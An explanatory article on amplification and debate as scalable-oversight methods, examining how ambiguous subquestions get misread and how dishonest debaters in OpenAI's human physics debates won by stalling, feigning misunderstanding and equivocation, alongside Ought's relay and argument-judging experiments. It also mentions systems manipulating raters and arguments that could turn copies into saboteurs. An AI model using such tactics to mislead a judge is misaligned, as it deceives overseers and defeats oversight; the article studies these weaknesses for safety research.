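# Ambiguous Subquestions in Amplification and Debate

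## How amplification and debate split questions

Amplification and debate are two proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for one person to check. Each splits a hard question into smaller ones that a person, or a model standing in for a person, can manage, then uses the answers to reach a verdict on the hard question. The parties send each other the smaller questions as text, and the receiver may interpret a question differently than the sender intended.

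Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer is whoever splits, answers or judges a question, and may be a person or a model. Training requires a way to evaluate the model's work. The rules of Go determine who won a game, and a person can check the label on a photo. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists tasks that neither rules nor people can evaluate in this way, including economic policy and the security of a large computer network. A city that builds a transit system does eventually learn whether the design was good, but only after about ten years, which is too late for training. If developers instead reward a system for the satisfaction its users report,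 it may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

### Amplification

Suppose a doctor has to advise a patient with a damaged knee on surgery or physiotherapy, and there is more evidence than she can read. She has an AI assistant and can run several copies of it. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, the work goes like this:

1. The patient asks the doctor which treatment is better for her. This is the first handover of words.
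2. The doctor writes a subquestion, say "How long is recovery after each treatment?", and passes it to one copy of the assistant (second handover).
3. The copy passes back a subanswer (third handover). The doctor reads it, writes another subquestion, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
4. She combines the subanswers into one answer, which goes to the patient and also to the developers who train the assistant (fourth handover).
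5. The developers train the assistant to produce that final answer straight from the original question.

The process then repeats with a slightly better assistant. At first the assistant's answers are random, so the doctor does all the work herself. It learns to copy the easy answers she can give unaided. With those available, she can split harder questions, and the assistant learns to answer those too. Each round adds only one layer of splitting, but the layers accumulate in the model, and if all goes well it ends up approximating an exponentially large team of doctors. The splits aren't preserved, since the trained assistant may reach its answers in a different way. Because a doctor's time is expensive, the developers train a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and use it to generate the training data, so the subquestions are also a model's predictions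 of what she would have asked.

The limit of this process is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put subquestions to perfect copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, but it is useful as an ideal, and *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* treats it as the upper bound on what amplification with a human overseer could achieve. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained its appeal in an interview with Daniel Filan. Every position in the tree holds a human who is trying to give a good answer, and the claim is that the tree as a whole will then give answers in keeping with what humans want.

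That claim assumes that hard thinking can be broken into pieces. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that worked on this question, uses its title phrase for the idea of breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Making the tasks mostly independent is the hard part. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asks whether a group of people who don't know the subject could jointly solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if each had 15 minutes with the book.

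In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded program splitting the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But the tasks used a notation in which every fact had exactly one reading, and in two of them a unique symbol in front of each question kept it distinct from the others. The experiments therefore didn't test whether amplification works in ordinary language, where subquestions can be misread.

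### Recursive debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the AI systems search for the right small question. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. In recursive debate, each round narrows to a single disputed subclaim, until the judge can decide it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to factored cognition, in which people also break a question into pieces small enough to settle.

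In the knee example, the doctor is now a judge and sends her question to two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers "surgery" and supports this with three subclaims: recovery is quicker, complications are rare, and the benefit lasts. Bob doesn't have to contest all of them, and objects only that recovery is not quicker. Alice replies with narrower claims, including that surgical patients in a certain trial recovered in six weeks on average. Bob disputes the six-week figure. Alice shows the doctor one row of the trial's results, the doctor reads it, and whoever was right about the row wins the whole debate. Both debaters train on her verdict as their reward.

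At every one of those steps, one party has to understand another's words. The debaters have to understand the judge, and the judge and each debater have to understand what the other debater says. The doctor also has to know what the people who ran the trial counted as "recovered", which is easy to overlook.

The same narrowing works for disputes about software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large code change in which each objection narrows the dispute, until the only question left is which version of a library the production system runs. A judge can look that up without understanding the code.

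The full argument for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to show anyone, so a debate follows a single path down it. Bob chooses the path, and because he wants to win, he heads for the weakest point he can find. If Alice's case holds even there, the rest of it is probably sound, which is why a judge can choose between two treatments based on one row of a table. Barnes describes one debater as having the tree in their head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf, a leaf being a question small enough to answer without further splitting. She adds that a single debate is evidence only if the opponent really is raising the relevant criticisms. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical matter.

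In amplification, an independent copy of the assistant answers each subquestion. Christiano and colleagues point out that in debate, the party answering the subquestions is defending a particular answer to the main question. That party can therefore misread an ambiguous subquestion on purpose to help its case, while a copy in amplification would misread it by accident.

### Why the pieces must mean the same to both sides

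The copy of the assistant that receives "How long is recovery after each treatment?" may never have seen the patient. It doesn't know that the patient delivers post on foot and asked because she wants her job back. The doctor sees the answer but not the work behind it. These limits are deliberate. Christiano and colleagues let the human look only at small parts of a large body of material, so that the method can handle more than one person could read. Some versions of amplification go further and restrict the overseer to a small fixed set of possible inputs. Irving and colleagues consider a similar limit in debate, where a judge faces a hundred statements and can follow only three at a time.

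Because nobody reads the whole tree, the parties' messages to each other must contain whatever one needs another to know. Whether the words are right depends on the question's intended reading, which is what its writer meant by it rather than what a dictionary would say. We can tell what the writer meant from how they would answer questions about its meaning. For example, we could ask the doctor whether a patient counts as recovered if her scan looks fine but she can't yet walk her round. If the doctor says no, then even an accurate answer about healing on the scan answers a different question. Some questions have no complete intended reading, because the writer never thought about certain cases and wouldn't know what to say about them.

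A misreading is hard to notice while using either method. Amplification has no outside measure of a good answer; the only standard is how the human combines the subanswers. If the doctor mistakes a figure about scans for a figure about work, her combined answer goes into the training data with nothing to mark it as wrong. In debate, the verdict on the last claim supports the first answer only if each claim kept its meaning from one step to the next. Suppose Alice's case for surgery depends on "recovered" meaning "back at work", but the row in the table reports patients who left hospital. The doctor can read the row correctly and still pick the wrong treatment.

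The 2018 debate paper contains one experiment, without language, on what happens when a debater can shift position. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing the image to a weak judge one pixel at a time. With six pixels in total, the honest program won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the same change lowered the honest program's win rate from 85.2% to 59.7%. This is at most an analogy, because a digit is not an ambiguous phrase and neither program could lie about a pixel. But it suggests how much a dishonest debater gains from not having to settle on one claim. In debates that use words, cross-examination is meant to remove that freedom by putting questions to a saved earlier copy of a debater.

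### The complexity-theory analogy

Much of debate's appeal comes from a theorem. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that can run only short checks (its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input) and ask which problems the program can settle with various kinds of help.

A judge working alone can settle the problems it can solve directly, a class called P. If someone gives the judge a finished solution to check, as a person might check a completed sudoku, it can settle problems in the larger class NP. Allowing an opponent to attack the solution adds another level of what is called the polynomial hierarchy, and each further round of reply adds one more. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve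 using memory that also grows only polynomially, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob picks again, until a single number is left. For a range of about a billion, this takes thirty rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test the last number for primality.

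Amplification can in theory solve the same problems as debate, because PSPACE also describes what a program can do by calling itself to polynomial depth. More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) showed that a judge can settle whatever debate can settle while checking only a logarithmic number of steps. This saves human time, but it also makes the result depend more on each step the judge reads.

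Irving and colleagues call their formal results "analogies only" and note that their model has judges who make no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. For ambiguity, the more important simplification is that the judge is a fixed function from statements to true or false. The same string of symbols therefore gets the same verdict wherever it appears, and neither debater can mean something else by it. The prime-counting argument works because "the number of primes in this range" keeps the same meaning while Alice and Bob cut the range in half, but the meaning of "recovery" may change when a question about it is split.

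### Where the proposals stand

Both remain research programmes. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), classes debate as "amplified oversight" and calls for trials on tasks where AI systems could surpass people. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might one day argue that a system trained through debate is safe, assuming, among other things, that the stakes are low. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded Resolution, a nonprofit whose research interests include theory and experiments on amplification and debate. Its founders warn that debate is useless if safe play exists but practical training never reaches it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a similar argument against relying on the PSPACE result,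 which shows which answers a judge could certify but not how a model would learn to give them.

Debate has a better experimental record than amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews studies in which human and language-model judges do better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that this benefit largely disappears when the debaters know no more than the judge. It also lists iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to actual training, testing whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model better reward labels after hearing a debate. However, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that debate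 can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory running such protocols in production.

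## How meaning is lost between honest overseers

Suppose the doctor wants good advice for her patient and every copy of the assistant in the tree answers as helpfully as it can. Misreadings will still happen, because a short written question leaves out most of what its writer knows.

### Forms of misreading

- A word can have an unclear boundary. Two careful people sorting photographs of women into blondes and brunettes will agree about most of them and disagree about auburn hair.
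- A reference can be unclear. The doctor writes, "Compare the new operation with the old one. How often does it fail?" She means the new one, and the copy looks up the old one.
- Context can be missing. A film critic calls some activists "rich kids", meaning immature adults in their twenties. Someone who sees only that phrase may take them for teenagers.
- The writer may not state the purpose of the question or how exact the answer has to be. "About six weeks" is a fine answer for a curious patient, but it doesn't help one whose sick pay stops after exactly six weeks.
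- The question may presuppose something false. "Why is recovery slower after physiotherapy?" invites an explanation even if recovery isn't slower, and a copy that sees nothing else may well supply one.
- The doctor can misread the answer on its way back up. A copy reports "no significant difference" between the treatments, meaning that the trial was too small to detect one, and she concludes that they work equally well.

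The copy that explains the slower recovery understood the question as the doctor meant it, but her belief was mistaken. This affects her final answer in the same way a misreading would, and a copy that had seen the trial results could have corrected her.

More information would help with most of these. It would help least with the unclear boundary, since the writer may never have decided which side of it auburn hair falls on.

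### How small errors add up

In a post on HCH, William Saunders, who has worked at Ought, described one way of picturing it. A worker called Bob, hired through a crowd-work site, sees a single question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or sends subquestions to other workers. A commenter compared the likely result to Chinese whispers, the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line of players. Each worker understands words a little differently, and the differences accumulate. Saunders agreed that this was a problem but said definitions and examples could counteract it.

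The comparison fits a crowd of workers better than it fits pure HCH, where everyone is a perfect copy of the same person and presumably uses words in the same way. But a copy can use words as the doctor does without knowing her current situation. It then knows what she usually means by "recovery", but not what she means by it for the postwoman she is seeing.

Another difference is that the message in the game travels only one way. In a tree an answer comes back, and the person who asked can notice if it doesn't fit. If the doctor hears that patients recover from knee surgery in two days, she will suspect the figure is for leaving hospital. She is less likely to notice when the wrong reading produces a plausible number.

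A rough calculation shows how quickly rare misreadings add up. Suppose each question splits into three subquestions, over four levels. The overseers then pass on 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 subquestions. If each one has an independent 0.99 probability of being read as its writer intended, the probability that all 120 are is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 0.30. A fifth level raises the number of subquestions to 363 and lowers the probability to under 0.03. If each of the 120 answers also has an independent 1% chance of being misread on the way back up, the probability for four levels drops to about 0.09.

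The 0.99 is an illustration, and none of the experiments described below measured the real rate. On average, 1.2 of the 120 questions are misread, but the calculation counts every misreading equally, though their effects differ a lot. A misreading at the bottom of the tree may spoil one figure out of 81, and the final answer may not change. If the misreading happens at the top, 39 further questions depend on the misread one, and the copies below can answer all 39 perfectly without anyone learning what the doctor wanted to know.

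### What a vote can repair

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that even skilled human participants sometimes misinterpret a question or a text and return a wrong answer by accident. Ought's remedy was to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote.

If the errors are independent, assigning three readers to each question and taking a majority vote reduces a misreading rate of 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. The probability that all 120 questions are understood as intended then rises from 0.30 to about 0.96.

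But the errors have to be independent. *Human checksum*, a blog post about checking crowdsourced work, describes a scheme in which one worker tags photographs by hair colour and another checks whether every woman in a tagged group is a brunette. If the first worker misclicked or got bored, there is no reason to expect the second to make the same mistake. The post says the two workers' errors are likely to coincide only in difficult cases such as auburn or dirty-blonde hair. The instruction itself is unclear in those cases.

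Copies of a single person or model are more likely than two strangers to misread a question in the same way, because they share a background as well as the wording. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, makes a similar point about persuasion in *Universality and security amplification*. If a clever argument would convince one copy of him to sabotage the group's work, showing it to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs. An ambiguous question would likewise mislead ten copies that all lean towards the same wrong reading. Voting can make things worse. If each copy has a 40% chance of choosing the intended reading, a majority vote will be right 35% of the time with three copies and about 2% of the time with 101.

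Participants in an online discussion of how amplification would translate a sentence ran into the same difficulty. One asked how the system would recover if the human at every position misunderstood a word. Another suggested running several versions of the query with different approaches or random seeds. The first asked what would happen if the whole field of linguistics were wrong about some concept, so that every human shared the error. The second conceded that randomness wouldn't fix that but hoped feedback on the final translation might.

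Even counting votes is difficult when the question is open-ended. Three honest copies might give the doctor three different good answers about which treatment suits her patient. Someone then has to decide which answers amount to the same advice, and can misread them.

### Short messages and clear messages

Longer questions are the natural remedy for missing context, but one version of amplification deliberately keeps questions short. Christiano proposed it because he was worried about sabotage. It uses what *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls a low-bandwidth overseer, who may see only inputs from a small finite set. These inputs include the original question and any answers that come back. If the set is small enough, developers can search it for "attacks", Christiano's word for messages that make an overseer stop cooperating.

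He estimates how much work such a search would take. A person who writes a test question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He guesses that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions seems feasible. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he isn't sure where in between attacks would begin.

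*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts the numbers into text. A set of 10⁸ possible inputs allows about 10 words of typical English, or two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000. A set of 10³⁰ allows about 38 words of typical English, or seven chosen freely. (Ordinary prose gets more words because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it.)

The doctor's question "How long is recovery after each treatment?" has seven words, which is within the safe limit. A clearer version might be "How many weeks after each treatment until a patient who delivers post on foot can walk a full round again?" That has 20 words, a length at which Christiano doesn't know whether attacks exist. The limit is on the number of possible inputs, not on length, so a stock phrase uses less of it than an unusual one. But clarifying a question usually means adding unusual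 details.

Christiano's argument for why splitting makes questions safer creates a second conflict. He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely he would be to pick it at random. He imagines that half the time he would pick a larger question and then one of its subquestions. A subquestion that could have come from many parents is therefore likely to be picked, which makes it simple by this measure. If each parent has N subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than its actual parent as long as that parent accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the subquestion's possible parents. With 16 subquestions, that limit is 1/32. This means that someone who sees the subquestion shouldn't be able to guess what it is for.

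His example is "when did [a] happen?", which could help answer either whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The answer "in the late 1920s" is precise enough to place the event after the flu of 1918, but not to place it before the crash of 1929. A copy that doesn't know which question it is helping to answer can't tell how exact to be, but on this argument its ignorance is part of what makes the system secure.

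Christiano is sure that his measure of complexity isn't the right one, and he notes that a subquestion may also be simpler than its parent for other reasons, so the figure of one in 32 shouldn't be taken too seriously. But when a subquestion becomes safer by leaving out information about its parent, the receiver probably needed some of what was left out.

A low-bandwidth overseer can partly avoid this problem by passing material on to other copies without looking at it. The patient's whole file can then be sent with the question, and the copies can ask about it one small piece at a time. But nobody reads the file as a person would, and the copies have to assemble its meaning from fragments.

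The discussion of translation included a sketch of how this might work for a sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". An overseer splits the sentence in two, has copies list plausible meanings for each half, and has others judge which combinations make sense. This process produces the literal reading, that the children were never able to sit still. The sketch's proposer said that finding the looser reading, that they tended not to sit still, would take a much deeper search and perhaps a large database of similar sentences. Most people would recognise both readings on seeing the sentence.

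Christiano accepts losses of this kind. He expects that an overseer who never sees a whole sentence will translate worse than a person does, and may be able to recommend little more than consulting a dictionary. He hopes the system can make up for this by learning to use outside sources, including human experts. Saunders pointed out a related problem in the discussion of his HCH post. A person who reads a question with a typo can often tell what the writer meant and answer that, but the less of the question an overseer sees, the fewer such mistakes they can catch.

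### Ought's relay experiment

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that Ought ran between September and November 2018 to test how well people could continue each other's thinking. A player worked for ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code, then passed a shared document of notes and the code so far to someone who had seen neither. The chain continued until somebody computed the right answer. Each problem would have taken one of these players 20 to 90 minutes alone.

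The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four. Twenty-five of the problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could understand the problem and track down the error in ten minutes.

One player later wrote that some of the documents ran to ten pages with no clear next step, and that a few times reading took up the whole turn. It was easiest to make progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. In a problem about primes, for example, someone had noted that the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and the player could write one without understanding the rest.

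This is some evidence that handing over context takes a lot of work even when nobody withholds it. It is much weaker evidence about misread subquestions, because the players could see the original problem and everyone's notes, which a copy in HCH can't, and Goldhaber and Evans didn't record whether anyone misunderstood a note. The low success rate may also be partly due to lack of time. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many of the problems got less time than a single person might have needed. Goldhaber and Evans also didn't rigorously compare the teams with people working alone. Goldhaber later commented that the experiment hadn't been very informative about the larger question, because the failures could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

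### Ought's experiments on judging arguments

Ought then moved from producing answers in pieces to evaluating them in pieces, which it calls factored evaluation. In the version it described in 2019, a judge chose between two experts' answers to a question about a music review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was too few to read the whole review, and could ask up to six follow-up questions. Each follow-up produced another pair of answers for a different judge to choose between. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months the original question still had no answer. Ought said at the time that it hadn't yet shown the method worked reliably.

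Ought (2020) reports an experiment with a simpler design that produced usable numbers. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a small tree of argument for the claim, with subclaims and short supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. A tree passed only if the judges accepted every step.

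Ought built 51 trees and collected 2,722 judgments. It had enough judgments of every step for 49 of the trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It compared three depths, and its counts for the two shallower ones include all 51 trees:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
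| The claim with subclaims, and subclaims with quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step separately for each depth, after seeing the data. Other cut-offs brought the accuracy of the deepest trees down to 55%. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the results didn't show whether the extra layer of subclaims helped.

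The list of errors is more useful for studying misreading than the accuracy. Using one fixed cut-off, Ought reviewed nine false claims that the judges had accepted and twelve true claims that they had rejected. It found that ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three of the wrong acceptances, and that ambiguous or badly defined claims contributed to three of the wrong rejections. Other causes were more common. In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

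The critic's "rich kids" come from one of these trees. The false claim was that the film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the film's characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were older, and one of them was a college graduate. But that evidence was scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and the rebuttal could quote only 200. Ought says that for claims like this, a reader who has only the quotation might reasonably think the claim more than 60% likely to be true, while a reader who has the whole review would put it below 10%.

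In another tree, the error came in combining the subclaims. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges accepted the step from these to the main claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Even if every subclaim was accurate, the judges read too much into "excited that the film is spreading".

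Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought took this as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough to them. They may have been reading the claims differently, but Ought didn't ask them what they took a claim to mean. It also didn't measure the effect of missing context by showing the same step to some judges with more context and to others with less. Many participants saw more than one step of the same tree, so they weren't fully isolated from what other participants saw, though Ought left out the judgments of those who said this had affected them. Commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the researcher Wei Dai wrote that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

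### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody needed these experiments to know that problem factorisation would fail. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and disagreed with its defenders, who say that everyone in it is trying to help, unlike real bureaucrats. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too, and that their organisations fail because it is hard to coordinate people and design the interfaces between them. He offered the piece as a one-sided statement of his intuitions, which were harsher than his considered view.

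One of Wentworth's examples concerns meaning directly. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in contract law would. He says people have had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to solve this problem, and they haven't.

A commenter with experience of engineering teams described something similar. Ten people can design a more complex device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the task largely overlap. The commenter expected the project to collapse if a company replaced them with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time.

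Another commenter objected that companies get more done with more people by dividing up the work. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, citing assembly lines. But he claimed that amplification needs nearly every problem to divide well, including every subproblem of making AI safe, and that a single one that doesn't could ruin the result.

Dai questioned the comparison with human organisations, because economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of firms and markets to participants wanting different things, and copies of one person would want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side and still had plenty of coordination problems. A third participant supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating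 what each of them could do. They stopped when they put a price on infection risk, because a price conveyed what an activity was worth to someone more easily than a discussion did. On this view, people who share goals still have to work to find out what the others know.

The reply most relevant to ambiguity came from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. He had predicted before the relay experiment that ten-minute turns would be far too short for the harder problems, so its results hadn't changed his mind. He pointed out that a company has to train every employee in its procedures, and that the cost grows with the number of employees. In amplification, one model fills every position, so developers could work out an elaborate protocol once and have every copy follow it. The protocol could include conventions for wording and interpreting questions. Wentworth accepted this argument. He added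 that if the case for HCH depends on it, then it should be more central to the proposals, and testing such protocols on people should be a high priority.

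## How a dishonest debater profits from an ambiguous claim

Shah's suggested shared conventions would help copies that want to understand each other. But in a debate, one side may be defending a wrong answer and can benefit from a phrase with two meanings. The best evidence of how people exploit such phrases comes from debates that OpenAI researchers ran in the second half of 2019.

### OpenAI's physics debates

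In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that they wanted a way to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. They tested methods using people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a question argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked.

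The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks how the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The researchers looked for puzzles that smart, attentive judges often got wrong but debaters reliably got right, and that had no single decisive argument for the answer. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

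Barnes and colleagues describe what they saw and give examples, but they don't include a table of accuracy. They started with a statistical design in which crowd workers judged debates made up of statements of up to 350 characters, roughly 60 words. These workers were to be compared with others who had seen no arguments or only a single explanation. The researchers gave this up, partly because the workers rushed. They then tried very capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but even these judges weren't reliable. After that, the team mostly tested new rules internally and revised them whenever someone found a way to cheat. This is a good way to discover tricks, but it can't show how often a trick would work on other judges or other questions.

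### Evasion in free text

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters could often avoid the weak part of their argument. They ignored questions, and the judge lost track of which ones they had answered. They pretended to misunderstand a question, or complained that it wasn't specific enough to answer. A debate was supposed to narrow to one disagreement, but in many of them both debaters repeated the most persuasive parts of their cases.

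In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then added a question of their own. Barnes and colleagues say the opponent was only pretending not to understand, to stall and take control of the debate. A judge who knows little physics couldn't tell that from the text, because an honest debater might reasonably have asked whether the overall density stayed constant.

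Dishonest debaters also gained from setting the framework. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but together led the judge to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this framework did worse than one who had presented a better framework first.

The researchers responded by making the debates recursive, with strict rules. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither sets the terms for the other. Each states a position and supports it with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters (roughly 40 words) in total. Each then has another 250 characters for all their objections to the opponent's argument. The opponent either concedes or challenges each objection, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The researchers hadn't settled who should choose it, so to be conservative they let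 the dishonest debater choose. The judge decides the debate on the final round and uses earlier rounds only for context.

These rules made it harder to change the subject, but they exposed a different problem. A debater who had to defend a specific short claim could still choose what it meant. Because the judge now focused on one part of an argument at a time, a phrase could mean one thing in one part and something else in another.

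### One claim with two readings

Barnes and colleagues reduce the trick to a simple form. A dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, and argues for it in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

X can be read as X1, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or as X2, which implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges step 1, the dishonest debater claims to have meant X1. If the honest debater challenges step 2 instead, the dishonest debater defends it using X2. Either way, the dishonest debater wins the disputed step, although no single reading makes both steps correct.

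This is equivocation, the use of one expression in two senses in an argument that fails if either sense is used throughout. Barnes and colleagues liken it to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The listener in an ordinary argument hears both the bold claim and the retreat, but the verdict in recursive debate depends on the last step, so the dishonest debater only has to defend one reading to the judge. In the knee example, Alice could do this with "surgical patients recover in six weeks" if it were true of healing on a scan but false of going back to work.

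A dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity even in a count of primes. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose the debater claims there are five, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime. A judge who checks only the second count could accept it by assuming that 5 is included, and a judge who checks only the addition could accept it by assuming that 5 is excluded.

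### The iceberg's displacement

The primes are easy to sort out because "between" has few possible meanings. The physics debates produced phrases that were much harder to pin down. Several puzzles involved an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water, and the debaters needed to talk about "the displacement due to the iceberg". Barnes and colleagues found that each part of this phrase had more than one reasonable reading:

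- "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the air bubble. If it means the ice alone, its mass doesn't change when the air escapes.
- "The displacement due to" it can mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the volume of water that its weight pushes aside. The second volume is larger, because it includes the part of the air bubble that is under water.
- "Weight" can mean the downward force, or mass multiplied by gravity. These differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little.
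- The iceberg displaces air as well as water, and a debater could be talking about either or both.

Together, these choices allow more than a dozen combinations, though some would be odd things to mean. Finding the intended one might take four or five yes-or-no questions.

One dishonest debater used the phrase to argue for a wrong answer, claiming that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This sounds right and is partly true, since the iceberg does settle as the air leaves, putting more of the ice below the waterline. But the iceberg still weighs almost the same, so it pushes aside almost the same amount of water, and the level doesn't rise. In the two-step form, X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

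| What X could mean | Is it true? | Does it imply that the water spills over? |
|---|---|---|
| X1: the remaining ice takes up more room below the waterline | Yes | No |
| X2: the whole iceberg, including the air, pushes aside more water | No | Yes |

The dishonest debater could talk about the ice when the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, and about the whole iceberg when the honest debater denied that the water would spill.

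### Why asking or penalising doesn't settle it

If X1 and X2 were the only possible readings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant. Barnes and colleagues accept this, but say the trick becomes serious when nobody can make the phrase precise within the amount of text the judge can read. Explaining one term usually brings in others that need explaining. As long as two readings remain, the dishonest debater can wait to see which step the honest debater attacks and then choose a reading.

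The honest debater can instead point out the switch. In the wording Barnes and colleagues suggest, the opponent first used the claim to show that the total amount of displaced water increases, but now defends only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. This takes about 220 of the 250 characters the rules allow for all of a debater's objections in a round. The judge also has to remember an earlier round, compare it with the current one and follow a distinction between two kinds of displacement. The researchers say that such replies might work sometimes but didn't seem to work reliably. They expected the problem to be much worse with concepts less familiar than volume, which most people already have some idea of.

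More careful writing wouldn't always help. Barnes and colleagues show this with the formal model of debate, in which a program with limited time replaces the judge. In their example, a computation takes an exponential number of steps, and its memory at any moment holds more than the judge could read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the memory at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the judge could read full descriptions, at least one half of the computation would contain a visible error, and the honest debater would attack that half.

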